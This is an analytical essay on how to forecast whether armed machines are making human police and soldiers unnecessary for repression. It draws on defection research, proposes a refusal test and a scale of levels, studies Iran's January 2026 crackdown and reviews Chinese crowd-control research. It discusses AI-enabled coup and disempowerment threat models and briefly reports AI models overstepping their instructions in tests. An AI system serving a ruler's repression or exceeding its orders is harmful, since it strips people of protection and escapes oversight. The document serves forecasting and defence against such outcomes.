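# Leading indicators that human enforcers are ceasing to be necessary for repression

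## Why rulers have needed human enforcers

Political repression is a government's use or threat of force against people who oppose it or might come to oppose it. It takes many people to watch suspects, make arrests, guard prisons, break up protests and, as a last resort, shoot. Those who do this work directly are enforcers: police officers, paramilitaries, soldiers on internal duty, prison guards and militia members. Rulers who govern by repression have so far had to recruit enforcers in large numbers and keep them willing, because enforcers can refuse orders. Surveillance software, drones and armed robots might take over enough of the work to change that. For an outsider, forecasting whether this is happening in a given country starts with understanding what a ruler would escape by needing fewer enforcers.

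### Two checks on a ruler

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over economies, cultures and states as AI takes over their work, distinguishes two ways in which a ruler who depends on enforcers is vulnerable to them. The security forces as a body can overthrow the government or let someone else overthrow it, so the government cannot antagonise them too much or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from. A unit, or one person in it, can also refuse to carry out particular orders.

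Defection means any refusal by enforcers to carry out orders, not just changing sides. In *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016) count desertion and also shirking, in which a soldier stays at his post but does nothing. Shirking is hard for a ruler to guard against because, unlike a coup, it doesn't require soldiers to plot together and trust one another.

Rulers have tried to escape both checks for as long as they have had armies, mostly by choosing carefully who serves. *Explaining Military Responses to Revolutions* (Barany, 2013) reports that the Soviet Union usually posted conscripts to distant republics in mixed units and kept weapons away from some nationalities, including Uzbeks and Turkmens, who went to construction battalions instead. Other rulers set up privileged guard units beside the regular army. The other standard method is patronage, in which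 a ruler gives pay, housing, business privileges and impunity in return for loyalty.

These methods have a mixed record. Kwame Nkrumah's guard regiment in Ghana deepened the resentment of the regular officers. Haile Selassie built Ethiopia's Imperial Guard to be loyal to him personally, but it tried to depose him in December 1960 while he was abroad. The Shah of Iran vetted every promotion above the rank of major in an army of 400,000, and when the revolution came in 1978, his generals were so unused to making decisions that they could not act boldly. In *Military Defection*, Dahl (2016) found more generally that defection is more likely in regimes whose leaders have used a broad set of coup-proofing strategies, meaning measures that protect a ruler from his own forces. It seems that protecting against the first check can make the second worse. Each of these methods also only replaced some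 people with others, who could refuse too.

### What the research on defection found

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) is the best-known attempt to measure how much defection matters. It covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, nearly all of which aimed to remove a regime, end an occupation or secede. A campaign counted as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. Significant concessions short of the goal counted as limited success. Defection meant a large-scale, systematic failure to carry out the regime's orders, so routine individual desertions did not qualify.

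Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. In a statistical model of the campaigns that regimes met with violence, defections by enforcers more than quadrupled the chances of success. Support from a foreign state more than tripled them, and international sanctions had no effect.

The fourfold figure is better read as a change in the ratio of success to failure than as a multiplier on the probability of success, because the model compares success with the other possible outcomes. If we leave limited success aside, a campaign with a one in three chance of success (a ratio of one to two) would move to about two in three (four to two).

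Even this probably overstates the effect of defection alone. Stephan and Chenoweth call their causal claims tentative because they recorded each campaign only at its peak year, which loses the order of events. Soldiers also tend to leave a side they expect to lose. Barany lists the generals' estimate of the regime's strength among the factors that decide their choice, so some defections will be a result of a campaign's success rather than a cause of it. Stephan and Chenoweth also concede that their data may overrepresent successful campaigns, because nobody can count the movements that a regime crushed early. Those missing cases matter here because they are the ones in which enforcers most likely obeyed orders.

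Stephan and Chenoweth found no significant difference in defections between nonviolent and armed campaigns, though they had expected nonviolent methods to produce more because soldiers have less to fear from people who are not trying to kill them. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, think that earlier measures combined too many kinds of disloyalty. When they separated the kinds, they found that nonviolent campaigns made shirking, open criticism of the regime and withdrawal of support more likely, while desertion and side-switching were more likely in violent campaigns. If they are right, much of the protection that unarmed protesters get from defection is quiet and depends on many individuals having some discretion over how hard to try. A ruler who replaced those individuals with machines would remove that discretion.

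Refusal is also fairly common once a movement is large. According to Levine's summary of Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works*, 60 per cent of the larger nonviolent campaigns achieved defections in the security forces.

### Who refuses and who fires

Barany asked what an intelligence analyst would need to know to guess which side an army will take when a revolution breaks out. He lists information about four things, in descending order of importance: the armed forces themselves, the state's treatment of them, the society they come from, and the outside world. Within the armed forces, he ranks internal cohesion highest, meaning the absence of splits between ethnic groups, between elite and regular units, or between senior and junior officers. He says the weight of each factor depends on the country and sees no substitute for knowing the case well, though he told the radio station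 KGOU (2016) that in some cases the army's loyalty is clear enough for a confident prediction.

Barany comes closest to a simple rule when he discusses conscription. Draftees resemble the general population, whereas volunteers are people drawn to discipline and hierarchy. Uprisings succeeded in seven countries where Barany counts the soldiers as conscripts: Serbia and Montenegro (2000), Georgia (2003), Ukraine, Lebanon and Kyrgyzstan (all 2005), and Tunisia and Egypt (both 2011). They failed in four where he counts the soldiers as professionals: Burma (2007), Zimbabwe (2008), Iran (2009) and Bahrain (2011).

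Eleven cases explained in hindsight are weak evidence, though the split between them is striking. Syria is on neither list, although Barany describes its military violently suppressing peaceful protests in Daraa in March 2011. Nepstad (2016) points out that Alawites made up 11 per cent of Syria's population but over 90 per cent of its security chiefs and military officers. She argues that soldiers from a dominant group are likely to stay loyal to the state that keeps the group dominant.

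The uprisings in Tunisia and Bahrain, which began within weeks of each other, show how much the make-up of a force can matter. Tunisia's army consisted of conscripts. President Ben Ali had favoured the police over the army for years, the soldiers saw little legitimacy in his regime, the uprising was extremely popular, and the troops were open to fraternising with the crowds. The army sided with the uprising and Ben Ali fell. Bahrain's army consisted, in Barany's description, of regime loyalists and mercenaries. The regime treated its troops well, and they were Sunni Muslims like the rulers, while most of the protesters belonged to the Shi'a majority, whom the state largely kept out of the military. The soldiers therefore had strong reason to fear the protesters' victory, and they helped the king put the uprising down. Neighbouring Gulf states also intervened on his side, but Barany doubts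 that this changed the army's decision.

Bahrain shows that human enforcers are not a guarantee against repression. A ruler who can fill the ranks with people who dread the opposition has already weakened the second check, without any robots. Defection can also help a movement win and still leave the system much as it was, as Chenoweth argued in openDemocracy's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation*, using the example of Egypt, where the army abandoned the president in 2011. Still, the checks limit how far a ruler can go against people his enforcers are unwilling to hurt.

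### The claim that machines could remove the checks

The worry that machines could lift this limit predates the current generation of AI systems. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) wrote that military AI could let a small group rule by force without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. He thought this was a greater long-term danger than the imprecision of robot weapons, which was then the main subject of debate. He followed national security analysts in considering capabilities as well as intentions. A leader may have no wish to turn an army of robots on the government, but on this approach his ability to do so is reason enough to take the threat seriously.

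Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators rely on others, because fighting, administration and production all take many people, and that this spreads power around. Sufficiently advanced AI, together with robots that can fully replace soldiers, would let a ruler fill those posts with systems built to be loyal to a single person. This would remove what they call a crucial check on power throughout history, people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders. A ruler would not have to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when these could keep the rest from intervening. Once in power, the new ruler could replace strikers with AI workers and, in time, replace the allies who had helped him.

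Engineers could build the check into the machines, but somebody would have to specify when a machine should disobey. Davidson and his co-authors do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, and they expect pressure to make such systems follow the law. Hibbard likewise thought that an AI designed around human values would be unlikely to stage a coup for an elite. However, military AI systems in use when Forethought published followed instructions and left questions of legality to their human operators. Preserving the check would mean fielding weapons that sometimes refuse a commander who insists that his order is lawful, and commanders may well not want them. A war or an emergency would add pressure to deploy first and settle such questions afterwards.

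Much therefore depends on who writes the specification. Forethought proposes safeguards such as independent audits, several competing suppliers and legislative oversight, but the analysis behind them is specific to democracies. In an autocracy, the person the safeguards should restrain is also the customer. This seems to be the weakest point in the reassuring reply, because the reply fails where repression is already heaviest.

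Forethought assumes that replacing human enforcers would take AI that surpasses top human experts and robots that can do everything a soldier does. In April 2025, it considered such systems far beyond what existed, though plausible within five or ten years. Some rulers may need much less capable machines. Seizing a state means overcoming or deterring other armed forces, whereas a ruler who already holds office and wants to clear an unarmed crowd has an easier task.

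Kulveit and colleagues describe how a similar outcome could arise without any official intending it. They argue that states serve their populations partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. AI could reduce that need, much as oil or similar income does in rentier states, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and can use the income to buy the loyalty of elites and the military. Governments would adopt AI to compete with other states, to lower administrative costs, and to have staff who do not take bribes, build independent power bases or object on grounds of conscience.

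They add a mechanism that the defection research does not cover. A state with good enough surveillance might predict unrest and shut it down before it put pressure on anyone. Soldiers would then never face the large, mixed, peaceful crowds that Barany thinks they are least willing to fire on. The ruler would still employ enforcers who could refuse orders, but situations where refusing mattered would become rare.

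Both works argue from mechanisms and historical parallels. The defection research supports them indirectly by showing that opposition movements have benefited greatly when human forces refused to repress them. It cannot show that machines will replace those forces on the scale required, or that rulers will trust the machines. The answers will depend on the country, and the evidence will emerge gradually.

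### Why the warning has to come early

Economists classify such evidence by when it appears relative to a particular event, such as a recession. Applications for permits to build houses are a leading indicator because they fall some months before the economy as a whole turns down. Factory output is a coincident indicator because it falls during the downturn. Long-term unemployment is a lagging indicator because it keeps rising after the worst is over. In practice, it matters when outsiders can see the sign, because a figure that moves early but stays secret for two years gives no warning.

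A central bank that learns of a recession three months after it began can still do some good by cutting interest rates. A lagging indicator is much less useful for detecting that a ruler has stopped needing human enforcers, because the checks on repression depend on that need. Police officers and soldiers can bargain over what they will do only while the ruler needs them. Courts and legislatures need someone willing to enforce their decisions against him. Protests work largely by putting enforcers in a position where some of them will refuse to act. Once the ruler no longer needs enforcers, all these groups can do little to stop him, and researchers at Forethought fear that he could stay in power indefinitely.

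The checks are also nearly invisible when nobody is testing them. Dahl observes that regimes that look extremely stable can collapse quickly once a nonviolent uprising begins. A quiet decade could mean that the enforcers are loyal, that they would defect at the first large demonstration, or that the ruler no longer needs them. The direct test is whether repression would continue if most ordinary enforcers refused to take part, but a country may go many years without an event that shows this. Kulveit and colleagues want measures of how much influence people still have over their states, but they admit that many such systems have no outside reference point to measure against. A forecaster therefore has to rely on earlier signs, such as what governments plan, buy, staff and fund.

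## Defining the event to be forecast

A forecaster first has to decide which event the indicators are meant to predict. The claim that human enforcers are becoming unnecessary may mean that a government employs fewer of them, that it equips them with machines, or that it could continue its repression if they refused to take part. The first two can happen without the third. A government could halve its police force, give the remaining officers drones and cameras, and still fall within a week if those officers stayed at home.

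### Why headcount and equipment can mislead

A police force can shrink because the state is short of money or because young people find better jobs. This doesn't make the ruler less dependent on the officers who stay, and it may make him more so. Suppose that clearing the main square of a capital takes 5,000 riot officers. A government with 20,000 can still clear the square if 15,000 of them refuse. If it cuts the force to 8,000, it can clear the square only if no more than 3,000 refuse. A force can also stay large after the ruler stops needing it for repression, because he may keep police to direct traffic, investigate burglaries and provide jobs for loyal families.

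A government can also have better equipment and still depend fully on human enforcers. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) describes police robots in China that scan faces in public places and follow anyone on a wanted list until the police arrive. The police can find more people this way, but the officer who arrives can still let the suspect go. Tokson, a law professor, expects automation to go much further. An automated police force would need far fewer people than a traditional one, and in the extreme case one person controlling it could dominate an area without any human allies.

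The event to forecast is a country reaching the point where repression would continue even if human enforcers refused en masse, because machines do the work. That point lies somewhere between robots that still wait for an officer and a ruler who needs no one's help.

### The refusal test and the required group

The refusal test is whether repression would continue if most ordinary enforcers refused to carry it out. Its terms need tighter definitions, because two forecasters could accept the test and still disagree about any given case.

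"Most" means nine in ten ordinary enforcers in every force the ruler could send, including elite guards and foreign militias. If the test covered only the forces likeliest to refuse, a ruler with a loyal guard would seem not to need enforcers. An ordinary enforcer is anyone who does the work by hand or steers a single machine, since a drone pilot who refuses removes only one drone, just as a riot officer who refuses removes only one officer. In this thought experiment, engineers, commanders and operators who each run many machines keep working. The refusal lasts thirty days, and the government finds no substitutes. Repression continues if it still achieves its purpose, so dispersing a crowd that returns the next morning doesn't count.

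Refusal has to include holding back from using force as well as open disobedience. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in 2024 and sent troops to take over the National Assembly building, staffers and members of parliament barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back. The soldiers did not mutiny, but they did not fire, and the operation failed. According to Tokson, one soldier pointed his rifle at an opposition spokeswoman who had grabbed it, then backed down when she asked whether he was ashamed.

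The required group is the smallest set of people whose cooperation is enough to carry out a given act of repression. If N people can do the work and k of them are needed, refusal stops it only when more than N − k people refuse, a share greater than 1 − k/N. In the capital with 20,000 riot officers, k is 5,000, so more than three quarters would have to refuse. After the cut to 8,000 officers, refusal by just over three eighths would stop it.

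A ruler can therefore protect himself by raising N or by lowering k. Rulers have long raised N by recruiting more men than they need and spreading them over rival forces. Machines could give them a new way to lower k. With a large enough N, a government could survive refusal by nine in ten enforcers without any robots, so the definition of the event requires that machines do most of the physical work.

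### Applying the test function by function

Finding opponents is probably the function where k has fallen furthest. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compare six AI systems, including surveillance platforms in China and Russia, and note that AI has dramatically reduced the labour needed to watch people on a large scale. If most human watchers refused, cameras would still record and software would still match faces, but the government would only have a list of names.

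Making an arrest means climbing stairs, getting through a door, finding the right person and taking him away. Tokson mentions robots that knock suspects over or fire nets at them, but a person then has to pick the suspect up, so arrests would largely stop if officers refused. Still, a ruler may need fewer officers than the number of arrests suggests, because the arrests can be spread over time. If a team of five can make two arrests a day, then 500 teams, or 2,500 people, can arrest 50,000 people in fifty days. A ruler who doesn't trust his force of 100,000 as a whole may well find 2,500 people in it whom he trusts.

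A ruler has hours rather than weeks to disperse a crowd, and he may face crowds in many cities at once. Without machines, this takes a great many enforcers at the same time, so their refusal to obey is especially dangerous to him. Crowd dispersal is also probably the easiest physical task to hand over to machines, since a machine can frighten or injure people from above without grasping or carrying anything.

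Holding ground means keeping the streets under control after clearing them. Somebody has to be there day and night, check who comes and goes, and stop people from gathering again. A machine that can clear a street for an hour may be unable to hold it for a week, because its batteries run down and residents learn how to damage or avoid it.

Guarding prisoners is harder to judge. Locks and cameras let a few guards confine many people, and the locks would still hold if the guards refused to work for thirty days. But the prisoners would have no food or medical care, and nobody could admit new prisoners. Such a prison is of little use to a government making mass arrests, so a forecaster should count it as failing the test.

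Automation also creates work, because somebody must charge, repair, load and update the machines. If these workers refuse, the effect is usually slower than when riot officers walk away, which breaks their line immediately. A fleet of drones may keep flying for days after its technicians go home, and a two-night crackdown could be over by then. Engineers who can lock the control software are an exception, since they could stop every machine at once.

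A forecaster should record a separate answer for each function. For the main event, dispersing crowds and holding ground matter most, because a ruler who can do both has a good chance of surviving an uprising even if arrests slow down and prisons stop working.

### From 5,000 people to 85

In a hypothetical city, the government needs 5,000 riot officers to clear a large demonstration. It then buys 600 armed drones that can drop tear gas and shoot on command. The same task now takes 60 operators, who each supervise ten drones, plus 15 engineers and 10 commanders. The number of people required has fallen from 5,000 to 85, or by about 98 per cent.

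Each of the 85 can disrupt the operation far more by refusing than a riot officer could. An officer who stays at home removes one five-thousandth of the old force, while an operator who does so grounds a sixtieth of the fleet, and an engineer with access to the control software might ground all of it. On this reading, the ruler has made himself more vulnerable, because fifty people agreeing to refuse would hardly have mattered before but could now end the operation.

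On the other reading, needing so few people helps the ruler. He can interview every one of them, choose them from families that would suffer if he fell, and have someone listen to their calls. He can also pay each of them more. A Tehran police officer mentioned a bonus of about $25 in a report by the Media Line, a news agency, that The Jerusalem Post published after Iran's January 2026 crackdown. Paying that to 5,000 officers would cost $125,000, enough to give each of the 85 about $1,470. The ruler can also train a second team of 85, which raises N to 170, so that at least 86 people would have to refuse. Doubling a force of 5,000 would cost much more.

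The 85 would also find it harder to shirk. A riot officer can run slowly or aim over people's heads without anyone noticing, and unarmed movements seem to gain a good deal from this quiet refusal. Control software can log every instruction an operator gives, so repeated misses leave a record. Operators also sit far from the crowd, so protesters can't try to shame them face to face.

The better reading probably depends on how long the government has had the system. Soon after the purchase, only a few people may understand it, and a ruler who can't replace them has to keep them happy. Once training is routine and he has replacements ready, they lose most of their leverage. The time it takes to train a replacement therefore matters, as well as the number of people the system needs. Even with replacements ready, the 85 could turn the machines on him, so automation may raise the risk of a coup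 while lowering the risk of refusal.

### A scale and a forecasting question

The scale below grades a country by what machines can do and by what would follow if nine in ten ordinary enforcers refused.

| Level | What machines do | Result of mass refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond what ordinary vehicles, radios and weapons do | Repression stops |
| 1 | Help people to find, follow or target opponents | Surveillance goes on, but nobody clears crowds or makes arrests |
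| 2 | Some of the physical work, for example guarding a palace or clearing one square | Repression continues for a few days or in a few places |
| 3 | Most of the work of dispersing crowds and holding ground in the largest city | Both continue there for thirty days, though arrests and prisons may fail |
| 4 | Most of the physical work in every function, across the country | Repression continues |

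Level 3 is the event to forecast, because by level 4 a warning would be of little use. Level 3 also requires that the group needed be no more than one twentieth of the number of people the same task took without machines. The invented city meets this condition, at less than one fiftieth, but a government that has only halved its riot police does not.

The levels describe what a government could do, so a country might reach level 3 in a year without protests. A forecasting question needs some way to settle whether that has happened. One version, for any named country, is: "Will this country reach level 3 by 31 December 2031?" It resolves Yes if either of these things happens between the opening of the question and that date:

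- The government orders its forces to clear a protest of at least 10,000 people in its largest city, and at least half of the enforcers refuse or hold back. The government clears the protest within three days anyway and keeps the area clear for thirty, and machines deliver most of the force. Two independent sources, such as a UN inquiry and an international news agency, confirm each point.
- The government uses machines against a real crowd or in a full-scale exercise, and at least four of five judges, whom the question names when it opens, conclude from the published evidence that the country meets the conditions for level 3. Manufacturers' claims are not enough on their own.

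The event does not include cuts in police numbers, internet shutdowns, cameras that only guide officers, or the arrival of foreign troops. The judges decide a year after the closing date, because evidence from a country that has cut its communications can take months to emerge. If they can't tell whether the event happened, the question resolves No.

The exact thresholds are conventions, and other values would work as long as everyone used the same ones. Where refusal has actually occurred, half is enough, because forecasters might never see nine in ten refuse. Resolving to No when evidence is missing biases the results toward No, because the most secretive governments are the most likely to reach level 3 without being detected. The event itself should therefore be somewhat more probable than a Yes resolution.

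### Iran in January 2026

Iran's crackdown of January 2026 has a detailed public record, although investigators had to work from outside the country. Protests over the economy began on 28 December 2025, broadened to include demands for political change and spread to all 31 provinces. On the evening of 8 January, the government cut off the internet and telephones. The next day, the National Security Council reportedly ordered security forces to end the protests "without any restraint", according to the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026).

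The Mission received credible information that four kinds of enforcer deployed to the protests: national police special forces, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (a military force separate from the regular army), armed members of the Guards' Basij militia, and plainclothes agents. Witnesses in and around Tehran saw security forces fire shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns at crowds. The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026) reports that security forces in Karaj used tear gas to trap demonstrators in narrow alleys and then opened fire. The weapons that The Jerusalem Post lists from a separate UN expert's report range from machine guns on vehicles to batons and blades, all of which people hold or aim.

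People also carried out the patrols and arrests that followed. Videos analysed in *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) show heavily armed units patrolling several cities on foot and in vehicles a week later. Human Rights Watch (2026) attributes the mass arrests to the police, the Guards and their intelligence organisation, the Ministry of Intelligence, and prosecutors and judges. One human rights organisation put the number of arrests at over 50,000 by mid-February.

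Nobody has established how many people died. The government announced 3,117 deaths, an organisation that the Mission considers credible estimated over 7,000, and some groups claim more than 30,000. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN* (2026) summarises the Mission's September report, in which the Mission still could not settle on a figure but had "strong grounds to believe" that the toll was significantly higher than the official one. The crackdown did achieve its purpose. The UK government's *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* mentions only one recorded protest between 14 and 28 January.

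Refusal by one force would probably not have stopped the repression. *Why Iran Is Not Repeating 1979*, published by the Middle East Forum, an advocacy think tank, describes coercive power spread over overlapping organisations with redundant chains of command. Iran International judged that if parts of the regular army defected, they would probably still have to fight the Revolutionary Guards. The army's cooperation did help the repression. According to the Media Line, the army secured sensitive sites, which freed the Guards to confront protesters.

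If nine in ten people in every force had refused, it is hard to see how the rest could have controlled the whole country with millions in the streets. The Media Line gives estimates of around 290,000 Guards and up to 700,000 active Basij members. A tenth of these would be about 99,000 people. The protests reached more than 200 cities, which leaves fewer than 500 people per city, even with everyone on duty at once. A tenth of the police would add some more. Those who remained could still have killed many people and perhaps held parts of Tehran.

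There are signs that the government was short of people even without mass refusal. A teacher told the German broadcaster DW that the rows of soldiers he saw in Tehran before the worst shooting were "totally outnumbered". Witnesses in two northern provinces told Iran Human Rights, in *Eyewitness Accounts* (2026), that teenagers took part in the suppression. But *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found little evidence that the authorities had needed to rely heavily on elite units. The Media Line describes elite units as mainly responsible in acute situations. These two accounts imply that repression required groups of very different sizes, but both groups consist of armed people.

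Iran's leaders evidently took the possibility of refusal seriously. In a statement, the Guards' intelligence organisation threatened military personnel with trial for "defiance, desertion, or disobedience", though FDD's Long War Journal (2026) noted that this passage later disappeared. Officials told the Telegraph that the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, stayed in closer contact with the Guards than with the army or police because he thought the Guards were very unlikely to defect. An analysis quoted in *Iranian regime reaching out to the regular army* (bne IntelliNews) suggests that officials may have called protesters terrorists partly to make their own forces more willing to shoot.

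Some individuals did refuse. One Guard told the Media Line through an intermediary that he had not reported for work since 8 January. Death Penalty News, in *Iranian soldier sentenced to death for refusing to shoot protesters* (2026), repeats one rights group's claim about a soldier named Javid Khales. These refusals did not spread far enough to matter. The SAIS Observer's *Why the Iranian Protests Didn’t Topple the Regime (Yet)* (2026), an article in a student publication, points out that before soldiers defect, they need assurances that they and their families will be safe, and that the opposition had no public plan to provide them.

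Iran was therefore at level 1. The communications shutdown was the part of the crackdown closest to passing the refusal test, since a small technical staff could presumably impose it. It lasted about five months and helped hide the killing, but it could not clear protesters from the streets. The test measures how far a ruler depends on enforcers, which has little to do with how brutal he is, so the thousands of deaths in two days are compatible with almost complete dependence.

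### Objections to the definition

Level 3 could leave protesters less protected, even though the ruler would still depend on engineers instead of riot officers. Somebody always remains, and even Tokson's extreme case includes one person, but leverage over a ruler protects protesters only if the people who have it want to use it that way. Conscripts who share a crowd's background may hold back because they don't want to hurt people like themselves. An engineer whom the ruler has chosen for loyalty may use his leverage to ask for more money or a share of power, and then go back to work.

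The objection is stronger where the engineers work for a foreign supplier, which could withhold updates and spare parts. Even then, the fleet might keep working long enough to end an uprising, and the supplier's government may want the ruler to stay in power.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) raises a different problem, that AI leaves a regime unsure whom to repress. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold. A regime that sets it low punishes many innocent people and provokes a backlash, while one that sets it high misses real opponents. Because real opponents are rare, false alarms far outnumber correct ones. In the paper's example, a 99 per cent accurate system scans a million people, ten of whom are threats. It would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged would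 be a threat. Checking the flags by hand would bring back the human labour the system was supposed to save.

They go too far in claiming that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. If better software wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, there would be about 100 false alarms, which an ordinary police department could check. Better software would not solve the other problems they raise as easily. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and local officials adjust the data to please their superiors. The human check may also be weaker in practice than on paper, since Sania and her co-authors found that users' poor compliance with the rules can make human oversight meaningless. A weak check would remove the bottleneck but lead to more mistaken arrests, each of which requires officers.

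This is a good argument against the claim that a state could predict unrest and prevent it entirely. It applies much less to level 3, because a ruler who wants to clear a square doesn't have to know who is in it. Anastasopoulos and Lian observe that Iran's regime survived in January through extreme violence rather than technological control. Machines at level 3 could supply that violence without any improvement in prediction. Anastasopoulos and Lian also accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of people the state already suspects, which is what a government needs when it reviews footage after a protest.

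The last objection is that the machines might not obey either. Tokson assumes that automated systems will follow their commanders' orders. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI is starting to escape the control of law and government, and that authoritarian states are as exposed to this as democracies. His argument is based on legal theory, and he tested no AI systems. Developers have more direct evidence from their own tests, in which AI models sometimes overstep their instructions.

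A machine that exceeds its orders may hurt more people than its commander intended, so its unreliability would not protect a crowd the way reluctant conscripts do. A drone that drops tear gas also doesn't need anything like a frontier AI model. The objection matters mainly because a ruler who fears losing control of armed machines may insist that a person steer each one.

In the invented city, that would mean 600 pilots instead of 60 operators, and a required group of 625 including the engineers and commanders. This is an eighth of the original 5,000, well above the limit of one twentieth. The pilots would also count as ordinary enforcers, so if nine in ten refused, 540 of the 600 drones could not fly. A ruler who distrusts autonomous machines would therefore remain at level 2 and still depend heavily on human enforcers.

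## Plans, laws and drills that come before deployment

A government that wants to clear its streets with machines has a lot to do before it buys them in large numbers. Researchers usually come first, publishing papers and filing patents. Planners then set targets, lawyers settle what the police may do with an armed machine, instructors train operators, and commanders rehearse. A police force in a hurry can skip most of this. In 2016, Dallas police attached a bomb to a robot and used it to kill a gunman who had barricaded himself in a building after shooting five officers dead. This was a first, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. But a force can't improvise a fleet that holds a capital for thirty days, so level 3 should leave some traces in advance.

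The earliest signs have the longest lead time, the interval between when outsiders can see a sign and when the event happens. They also tend to be the weakest evidence. The strength of a sign as evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the sign is if the event is coming than if it is not. If a sign would appear in 60 per cent of the countries heading for level 3 and in 20 per cent of the others, its ratio is 3, so seeing it triples the odds that a country is heading for level 3. A country that started at odds of 1 to 50, or about 2 per cent, would move to 3 to 50, or about 6 per cent.

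### Research papers and patents

In April 2026, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported on a paper from the Engineering University of the People's Armed Police, the paramilitary force China uses against riots and terrorism. The paper, by a team led by Du Bo, appeared in the Chinese journal *Command Control & Simulation*.

The paper's scenario is set in a large city called "New City", where a rumour of a military coup has brought a crowd into the central square to storm the main government buildings. The two sides are called Red Force and Blue Force, and outside powers are inciting violence to delay Red Force's unification process. According to the Italian newspaper Il Giornale, the setting is clearly Taipei after unification with China.

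Red Force responds in four stages. Reconnaissance units first scan the crowd, and blocking units then close the roads with movable barriers. In the third stage, which is cognitive warfare, machines broadcast messages to the crowd and jam its communications. Finally, drones, unmanned armoured vehicles and robot dogs arrest the instigators with nets and tasers, and the rest of the crowd, left without leaders or internet access, goes home.

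The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun emphasises that no police officer or soldier takes part on the spot. An AI system coordinates the machines while human supervisors stay elsewhere. Il Giornale describes these supervisors as setting ethical limits rather than giving tactical orders, whereas TechRadar's *Robots are fighting wars and helping to quash riots* says that humans would still decide on arrests, remotely. The difference matters for the refusal test because people who approve each arrest can stop the operation partway through, after seeing what it does to the crowd, while people who only set limits would have to object beforehand.

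If the system worked as written, it would come close to level 3, but the obstacles are large. The machines would have to distinguish a violent instigator from a panicking bystander in a dense crowd. As with the prediction systems that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe, false alarms would outnumber correct ones. In a crowd of 10,000 with 50 instigators, software that is 99 per cent accurate would flag about 50 instigators and 100 bystanders. The problem would shrink if the machines pursued only people the authorities had already identified, which is how Il Giornale describes the arrest units, but then they would have nobody to arrest in a crowd with unknown organisers. A Beijing expert quoted by Kyunghyang Shinmun said that hackers could target the central AI system and its network.

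Much also depends on the assumption that the rest of the crowd would go home, but Iran's internet shutdown in January 2026 did not by itself empty the streets.

The paper is also far from being policy. Du works at a university, the journal publishes simulations, and the press coverage mentions no field trial, budget or unit with orders to try the idea. An author with the same name, possibly the same person, published in the journal nine years earlier. In *Assessment Method of Counter-terrorist Combat Capability Based on Uniform-Gaussian Cloud Model*, Du, Yu and Zhao (2017), then working at an Armed Police college in Urumqi, proposed a way to score counter-terrorism forces. Academics at police colleges write such papers as part of their job.

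Other countries produce similar research without heading for level 3. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *DDDAMS-based Urban Surveillance and Crowd Control via UAVs and UGVs* (2020) describes a planning and control system for watching cities and managing crowds with drones and ground robots. Six years later, Californians were still arguing over whether police should need a warrant to use camera drones, according to CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026). A single paper like Du's therefore probably has a likelihood ratio only a little above 1. Its most informative feature is that it aims to handle unrest with machines alone, whereas the Armed Police had long emphasised teams of people and machines.

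A trend across many papers would be stronger evidence than a single paper. Murdick, Chou and colleagues found in *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* that Chinese police and military organisations kept publishing more AI papers while their total output of papers fell. These organisations were far more active in computer vision than in robotics. Computer vision helps a government find opponents, which already takes comparatively few people. A shift towards robotics, especially machines that block or restrain people, would be more worrying. Most of these papers are in Chinese, so a forecaster who reads only English would notice the shift late.

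Patents are a delayed indicator, because most patent offices publish applications about eighteen months after filing. Inventors also patent many things that nobody builds, so simply counting patents is of little use. A stronger sign would be a police institute and a manufacturer jointly filing several applications for parts of one system, such as the barriers, restraints and control software. Finding no patents proves little, since governments can keep sensitive ones secret.

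### National plans

China had a national plan to deploy AI-powered robotic police officers in most cities by 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robocop can boost police patrol resources 10 fold survey finds*. That deadline has passed, but outsiders can't easily check whether the authorities met it because they kept the number of machines and their performance mostly classified, citing national security.

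The police robots visible so far look modest. In August 2026, CP24's *China puts robocops on traffic duty minus the arrest powers* described a wheeled robot at a junction in Hangzhou that spots e-bike riders without helmets, warns them politely and swings its arms in time with the traffic lights. It has no gun or power of arrest, and it is still part of a pilot. The Straits Times' *How to catch a baddie* describes a machine closer to physical enforcement, reporting that the Chinese company Nexwise has sold a net-firing robot dog to 30 prefecture-level cities, about a tenth of China's total.

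So the plan had some effect, but "robotic officer" can mean a talking traffic signal or a machine that could help clear a street. A forecaster should check what the machines in a plan are meant to do before checking how many are promised. The study behind the South China Morning Post's headline, led by Li Weiqing of the People's Public Security University of China, was about patrols, where even a tenfold gain would mostly help the police watch people.

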